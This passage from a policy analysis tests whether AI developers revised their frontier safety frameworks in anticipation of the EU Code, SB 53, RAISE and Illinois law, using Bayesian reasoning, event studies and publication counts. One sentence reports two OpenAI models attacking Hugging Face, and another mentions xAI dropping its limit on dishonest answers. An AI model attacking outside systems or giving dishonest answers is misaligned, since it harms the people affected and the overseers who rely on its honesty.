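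Microsoft also stopped promising to repeat its in-depth capability tests at least every six months, and now repeats them only when something materially changes a released model's risks. It attributed this change to "emerging industry standards" instead of regulation. This is plausible because, as METR notes, the Code still expects outside evaluators to test a company's most capable models at least every six months. Microsoft could have blamed regulation for both changes if it had only wanted an excuse, so the different reasons it gave suggest that somebody had thought about where each change came from.

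Other parts of the revision match particular laws more closely. Microsoft promised to publish all material revisions within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. It also committed to showing how its framework aligns with "international, national, or industry consensus" standards, a list close to SB 53's. It adopted a threshold based on 10^25 operations, the EU's figure, for heavily modified models from other companies.

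A company's policy can contain the same number as a rule without having taken it from that rule. Microsoft's 2025 framework required tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that later became law in SB 53. But the same figure had appeared in SB 1047 the year before, so the match is poor evidence that Microsoft was anticipating SB 53. Comparing a company's text with its earlier version helps avoid this mistake, because wording that predates a rule's first draft can't have come from that rule.

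### Testing a causal story against clues

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single case. The researcher works out what evidence a causal story predicts, looks for it, and asks how well rival stories would explain the same evidence. Social scientists use it when they have too few cases for statistics.

Political scientists use the term "hoop test" for a condition that an explanation must meet to remain possible. For example, a company can only have copied a rule if the text already existed. Passing the test proves little, since DeepMind could have read the final Code and still had its own reasons for adding a section on manipulation. But an explanation that fails is ruled out, which is why SB 53's wording cannot explain that section.

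A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be surprising if the explanation it supports were false. xAI's near-copy of the Code's wording is a smoking gun for the Code's influence. Different wording would have been only weak evidence against that influence, because a company can follow a rule in its own words.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, makes this reasoning explicit. One hypothesis is that the Code prompted xAI to rewrite its framework in June 2026. The other is that xAI would have rewritten it then anyway, perhaps because of a new model or because it wanted fewer numerical promises. The evidence is the copied passage on risk acceptance. All the numbers below are illustrative.

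Suppose the two stories start out equally likely, at 0.5 each. If the Code prompted the rewrite, the chance of such close copying is 0.8. If something else did, the chance is 0.2, since a company that had signed the Code might borrow its wording while revising the document for another reason. The probability that the Code prompted the rewrite is then

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

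The result depends on the ratio of 0.8 to 0.2, which is 4. The matching wording would be weaker evidence if a company could easily have picked it up elsewhere, for instance from METR's free template, which draws mainly on the Code. If the chance of copying under the rival explanation were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the result would fall from 0.8 to about 0.62.

The copied passages are not separate clues, because someone who has copied one paragraph from a document is likely to copy others, whatever the reason for the rewrite. Treating three passages as independent, each with a ratio of 4, would give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability above 98 percent, which overstates the evidence. The extra passages make it more certain that xAI used the Code as a source, which was hardly in doubt, but add much less to the case that the Code prompted the rewrite.

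xAI's deletion of its limits is evidence against the Code having prompted the rewrite, because the Code calls for measurable tiers. Suppose the chance of xAI dropping the limits is 0.3 if the Code prompted the rewrite and 0.6 otherwise. The odds that the Code prompted it then fall from 4:1 to 2:1, or a probability of about 0.67.

### When the clues fit more than one answer

Bayes' rule can also mislead if the researcher leaves out overdetermination, the possibility that either of two causes would have been enough without the other. For example, when Microsoft decided to revise its framework at all in February 2026, it might be that only the Code was enough to prompt the decision, that only the state laws were, or that either would have been. The researcher can start by giving each possibility a probability of one third.

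Microsoft's inclusion of harmful manipulation is a clue. Suppose the chance of this was 0.6 if only the Code was sufficient, and also 0.6 if the Code and the state laws were each sufficient alone, because the Code was sufficient in both cases. Suppose the chance was 0.1 if only the state laws were sufficient. The updated probabilities are then 46 percent for the Code only, 46 percent for either alone, and 8 percent for the state laws only.

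The clue nearly rules out the state laws as the only sufficient cause, but it doesn't show whether they would have been enough without the Code, and neither would finding more of the Code's wording in the document. A researcher would need evidence of what Microsoft planned to do about the state laws, such as a dated internal proposal for a framework that covered only their requirements. The Shapley calculation requires the same kind of evidence because it depends on what each rule would have produced alone.

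### New wording, old practice

A company's lawyers can rewrite a framework to match a law while its engineers work as before. Zhu connects the frameworks with sociological research on "decoupling", in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from how it works. Companies said less about the commitments they weakened, which fits that idea, but Zhu does not infer that they meant to mislead anyone.

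xAI's June framework looks like the work of someone adding legal text to an older document. Two different sections have the number 2.3. The passage describing loss-of-control scenarios as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify" is the same as in December, and so is the division of model behaviour into three "buckets". None of this proves that xAI's testing stayed the same, but the new wording is not evidence that it changed.

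Still, because SB 53 makes frameworks enforceable, a change in wording can matter even if practice doesn't change immediately. By dropping its limit on dishonest answers, xAI made it harder for California to penalise the company for releasing a dishonest model.

Outsiders can learn about companies' practice from the reports that accompany new models. If a company added manipulation to its framework because of the Code and took the addition seriously, tests for manipulation should start to appear in those reports. The AI Office can see more, because the Code entitles it to unredacted frameworks and updates. The Code also requires signatories to assess whether they have followed their frameworks, and to record any failures and the reasons for them.

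Companies may also choose their stated reasons to make themselves look better. If a company weakens a promise, it can attribute the change to regulation and appear to be obeying the law instead of lowering its standards. Crediting its own values is more flattering when the promise gets stronger. Anthropic did this when it traced much of its compliance framework to its own earlier practices, though that account may also be accurate.

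The European Commission promises companies that sign the Code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. A signatory therefore has a reason to describe even practices it already had in the Code's exact terms, which make the document easier for the AI Office to check.

SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that falsely says it follows its framework could therefore face a penalty, but one that gives a flattering reason for a revision probably would not. This makes a company's claim to comply with its framework somewhat more trustworthy than its account of why it wrote one.

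## What do vetoes, delays and threats of federal override reveal?

News can change a law's prospects overnight without changing any company's legal duties. For example, no developer had to obey SB 1047 before or after Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. If developers do safety work because they expect a law to require it, they should do more when the law becomes more likely and less when it becomes less likely. If they do the work because of pledges or new models, such news should make little difference.

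A company won't respond to every change in the odds, though. In the earlier example, early compliance cost 6 and rushed compliance cost 10, so the company acted early only if the chance of a law was above 0.6. News that cut the chance from 0.7 to 0.5 would stop its preparations, but a cut from 0.3 to zero would have no effect because the company hadn't started preparing.

The effect of a fall in the odds is also harder to observe than the effect of a rise. A company that has already published a framework saves little by taking it down, so a fall would mainly keep companies from starting new work.

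### How share prices date regulatory news

Economists often run this kind of test on share prices. Investors who expect a law to cost a company money will pay less for its shares as soon as they hear about the law, even if it is years away. In an event study, the researcher estimates how the shares normally move with the market and looks for a departure from that pattern on the day of the news. If the market falls by 1 percent and a share that usually matches it falls by 3 percent, the "abnormal return" is −2 percent.

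How far a share price moves depends on what investors already expected. Suppose a law would reduce a company's value by 10 percent, and investors think it has an 80 percent chance of passing. The price would already have fallen by about 8 percent. Passing the law would lower it by only another 2 points, while defeating the law would raise it by about 8. If nobody expected a bill to pass, its defeat would barely move the price.

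The method also works only if researchers know when beliefs changed. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, examined twenty major regulatory changes in the United States since 1887, using dates from standard sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. Neither monthly nor daily prices detected the effects well. Where it was unclear when expectations had changed, investors had generally anticipated the formal announcements. A 10 percent fall spread evenly over fifty trading days is about 0.2 percent a day, which is hard to distinguish from a share's ordinary movements.

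The sudden collapse of the US Senate's climate effort in 2010 gives a clearer result. The effort had aimed to cut emissions after 2013. Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, found that coal futures rose abnormally when it broke down, apparently because people began storing more coal, which would be worth more later with no limit coming. Lemoine estimates that the prospect of the law had already added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010, since it gave owners a reason to sell their coal sooner.

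No daily market price reflects AI safety work. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and a safety framework costs Google or Microsoft too little to affect their share prices. The best public substitute is the dates on which companies published safety documents.

### Five shocks

The table counts new versions of frameworks and related policies from Zhu's corpus in the 90 days before and after each shock. It leaves out files that companies replaced without changing the version label.

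| Shock | Expected effect on early compliance | Documents before | Documents after | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 veto, 29 September 2024 | Less | 1 | 1 | Seoul deadline approaching; first draft of the Code |
| Senate drops ban on state AI laws, 1 July 2025 | More | 2 | 2 | Final Code; EU duties began |
| EU proposes delays, 19 November 2025 | None for frontier safety | 1 | 3 or 4 | SB 53 about to begin |
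| Executive order, 11 December 2025 | Slightly less | 2 | 6 | SB 53 began; governor signed RAISE Act |
| House draft, 4 June 2026 | Unclear | 7 | 6 | Illinois enacted SB 315; EU enforcement approaching |

(Microsoft's February 2026 framework gives only the month, so it may or may not fall within 90 days of the EU proposal.)

These counts provide no evidence that the shocks changed what developers published. The number of documents stayed the same around the veto and the Senate vote. The number rose after the executive order, which, if anything, should have discouraged early compliance. But SB 53 took effect three weeks later, and Anthropic published four of the six documents.

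Vetoes, delays and threats of override are also a weak test of anticipatory compliance. If documents appear independently at an average rate of two every 90 days, a 90-day period with none will occur by chance about 14 percent of the time. So even a complete halt after one of the earlier shocks would not have been convincing evidence that the shock caused it. Writing a framework can take longer than 90 days, and much of the preparation for a law never appears in a public document.

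Other kinds of research give more reason to think that expectations matter. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of studies, reports that many papers found signs that expected regulation shaped companies' behaviour before it was enforced. But it warns of "symbolic compliance", in which companies adopt procedures and paperwork without changing what they do. Researchers can't tell this apart from real change by counting documents.

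### The veto that forecasters expected

Newsom said on 17 September 2024 that he had not made up his mind about SB 1047, according to *California's AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024). But Fortune (2024) reported that he was already talking about the "chilling effect" the bill could have, so his doubts were known well before the veto.

Before the decision, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, a play-money prediction market, gave a 77 percent chance of a veto. It gave the bill about a 23 percent chance of becoming law, 17 percent with Newsom's signature and 6 percent without it. The title of one online discussion, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, suggests that some forecasters thought the decision was close to even.

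If developers agreed with Manifold's forecast, they already thought a veto likely by 29 September. The veto lowered the forecast chance of the law by 23 points, which would not have mattered to a company that began preparing only when a law was more likely than not.

Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy 16 days after Newsom's veto, and most of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. That fits the idea that companies relax their commitments when the threat of regulation disappears. However, Anthropic probably wrote most of the policy before it knew what Newsom would do, and the changes it described concerned its experience with the first version.

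Seven developers published their first frameworks in February 2025, more than four months after the veto of SB 1047. They could have stopped work after the veto, so the bill can't have been their only reason for writing a framework. The Seoul deadline is the most obvious reason they went ahead.

### Why a vetoed bill is a poor control

The months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 don't show what developers do when no California law is coming, because his veto message left open the prospect of one. In the message, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* reprints in full, Newsom wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". The law firm Linklaters concluded that California's regulatory efforts were "far from over".

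Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* was more skeptical, and argued that the broader legislation Newsom said he wanted had even less chance of passing. SB 53 was indeed narrower than the bill he had vetoed, but a company that had assumed there would be no successor would have been wrong.

At one point in 2025, the Manifold market *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* put the chance of a new law at 47 percent. Manifold resolved it "yes" on 4 October, five days after Newsom signed SB 53.

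These figures give a rough idea of how much of the threat survived. Suppose that just before the veto, forecasters would have given a successor the same 47 percent chance if SB 1047 failed. The chance of at least one California law was then

0.23 + 0.77 × 0.47 = 0.59.

After the veto, the chance of having to follow some California safety law was 47 percent. That was a fall of only 12 points, about half as much as the fall in the chance of SB 1047 itself. The calculation is crude, because the 47 percent comes from a later date and the question would have counted laws quite unlike SB 53. But it shows why an unchanged pace of work after a veto doesn't prove that developers were ignoring California.

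The veto also changed the kind of law developers could expect. A developer might have stopped preparing for SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases but kept writing a framework, which almost any successor bill would require. Checking only whether companies published frameworks would not show whether they had stopped preparing for the ban.

### The moratorium that nearly passed

In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on 22 May as part of a budget bill, according to McDermott's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

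The vote makes the outcome look far more predictable than it was. The Senate's parliamentarian had ruled that the proposal could stay in the bill, according to Inside Privacy. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had then agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt certain state laws. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that this version had momentum until Blackburn withdrew. But 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the original proposal, so its survival was never certain. Contemporary reporting doesn't allow a more exact estimate of its chances.

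The collapse of the moratorium deal was a more useful shock to study than the SB 1047 veto because it happened during a single voting session. It should have made developers take state laws more seriously, especially those that had hoped for the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the top priority for major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

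Microsoft and Meta published no new frameworks in the next six months; Microsoft's came out in February 2026 and Meta's in April. xAI and Google DeepMind published new versions in August and September 2025, but the final Code had appeared nine days after the Senate vote, and the EU's duties had begun in August. Nothing in the public record suggests that the collapse of the moratorium led to either new version.

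Microsoft's and Meta's silence is only weak evidence against anticipation. Newsom had not yet signed SB 53, and he had vetoed its predecessor. The Senate vote removed one obstacle to state laws without making any particular law certain, so a cautious company could reasonably have kept waiting.

### An executive order and a European delay

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal officials to challenge state AI laws, but it could not repeal them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that overriding such laws generally requires an act of Congress. There is no good public measure of how likely companies thought SB 53 was to survive, before or after the order.

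Anthropic published its SB 53 framework eight days after the order, and xAI followed eleven days later. Both evidently still thought it worth complying, or at least saw little to gain from betting on a court case with the start date so close. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month, which pushed expectations in the opposite direction from the order.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, citing an anti-regulatory political climate, but that climate included much more than one executive order.

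The EU's delays can also help show whether companies respond to specific rules or to the general direction of policy. The Digital Omnibus postponed rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but not the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. A company that followed the details closely should therefore have kept up its frontier safety work, while one that saw the proposal as a sign of a wider retreat from AI regulation might have slowed down.

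OpenAI and xAI published documents citing the Code in May and June 2026, which suggests that they still took the August date seriously. But this doesn't show that they ignored the Omnibus, because they might have published earlier without it. A better test would compare one company's work on the postponed duties with its work on the duties that kept their dates. Developers publish too little about their work on the postponed duties for outsiders to make this comparison.

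### Federal bills that replace as well as remove

The 2025 moratorium would only have stopped enforcement of state laws, so the likelier it was to pass, the less reason a company had to prepare for those laws. The federal proposals of 2026 are harder to interpret because they would also create new duties.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the override would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models" and that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would also require audits of the leading developers every six months. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according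 to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.9 chance that it will have to undergo Illinois's audits in 2028. A federal moratorium with no audit requirement and a 0.3 chance of passing would lower this to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If the federal law also required audits, the chance of facing some kind of audit would instead be 0.3 + 0.63 = 0.93. The same threat to Illinois's law could therefore stop the developer's preparations or slightly strengthen its reasons to continue.

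By September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care and allow the government to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Zhu's corpus ends before that report appeared, so it cannot be used to test the draft's effect. Any later response would also be hard to credit to one draft, because members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by then (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

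### Predictions for New York and Illinois

The upcoming start dates allow a fairer test, because researchers can say what would count as evidence before they see the results. The table lists what would count for four practices.

| Practice | Points to anticipation | Points to the start date | Points to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72-hour incident reporting | Company adopts it before 2027 and internal papers cite the coming laws | Company adopts it from January 2027 | Company had it before March 2025, or still lacks it in late 2027 |
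| More detail in the framework | Company adds what RAISE asks for in late 2026 | Company adds it in early 2027 | Changes follow a new model and match no RAISE duty |
| Outside compliance audit | Company runs a trial audit in 2026 or 2027 against Illinois's requirements | Company hires its first auditor and fixes most problems in 2028 | Company's audits predate February 2026 and don't change |
| Specific promises in the framework | Company removes them shortly before audits begin | Company removes them after an auditor finds a breach | Company removes them at its usual rate |

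New York's and Illinois's 72-hour reporting deadlines both take effect on 1 January 2027, so reporting that month will not show which state caused a change, although it could show whether companies acted early. A company that already had a 72-hour deadline before the RAISE Act was proposed in March 2025 can't have taken it from either state's law, but it may have been preparing for SB 1047, which contained the same deadline.

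Early registration in New York would be weaker evidence of anticipatory compliance than it sounds, because companies must register by 1 January and one that registers in December is just meeting the deadline. Finishing a new incident procedure months earlier would be much stronger evidence.

Dated procedures could be persuasive evidence even if only a few companies adopted them. Suppose six developers each adopt a 72-hour procedure in 2026 or 2027, with every month equally likely. The chance that two or more would happen to choose December 2026 is about 2 percent. A serious incident could still lead several of them to act at once, so their papers would need to show why they chose that month. For example, after two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, any developer had a reason to report incidents faster.

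Illinois's audits, which start on 1 January 2028, allow a clearer comparison because neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires them. According to METR, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the audit report must describe any material departures from the law's framework requirements, give the reasons for them, recommend corrections and assess the developer's internal controls.

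A developer might do well in its first audit because it prepared carefully during 2027, because it had always followed its framework, or because it had rewritten the framework to be easy to follow. Trial audits would help to distinguish these cases. If a trial in early 2027 found twenty problems and the official audit found two, the developer probably fixed most of the problems before the duty began. If the trial also found only two, the law may have had little to correct. Comparing the frameworks used in the two audits would show whether the developer had improved its conduct or weakened its commitments.

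If Congress passed something like the June draft, its federal audit requirement would make it harder to tell whether Illinois law was the reason a developer commissioned audits. The number of audits would offer a clue, since Illinois requires one a year and the draft requires two. A moratorium on state laws with no federal replacement would provide better evidence. If a developer dropped its auditor the week after a moratorium passed, it had probably hired the auditor because of Illinois law. Customers, investors or its own managers may also have wanted the audits if the developer continued them.

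### The records that would be needed

The most useful records would show when a company began a change and who asked for it. For incident reporting, these include dated versions of the procedure, staff training records and the results of practice exercises. For audits, they include budgets, contracts with auditors, lists of problems found and the dates they were fixed. Minutes of managers' meetings and planning papers could show whether a project had a legal deadline from the start or got one later.

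Illinois's law will preserve only part of this. A developer must keep the full audit report while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, according to METR. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency may ask to see more. The auditor is entitled to whatever is reasonably necessary to check compliance, but the developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on site.

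An auditor can check a company's compliance in 2028 without knowing why it hired a security team in 2026. The company's planning papers may fall outside the audit, and lawyers' advice about a coming law is often confidential. A regulator that wanted to measure anticipatory compliance would have to ask companies to keep these records before they had a reason to discard them.

The same request could cover the earlier shocks. Neither Microsoft nor Meta published a new framework in the six months after the Senate vote, but a project list from either company for June and July 2025 might show whether anyone there began preparing for state laws after the vote.
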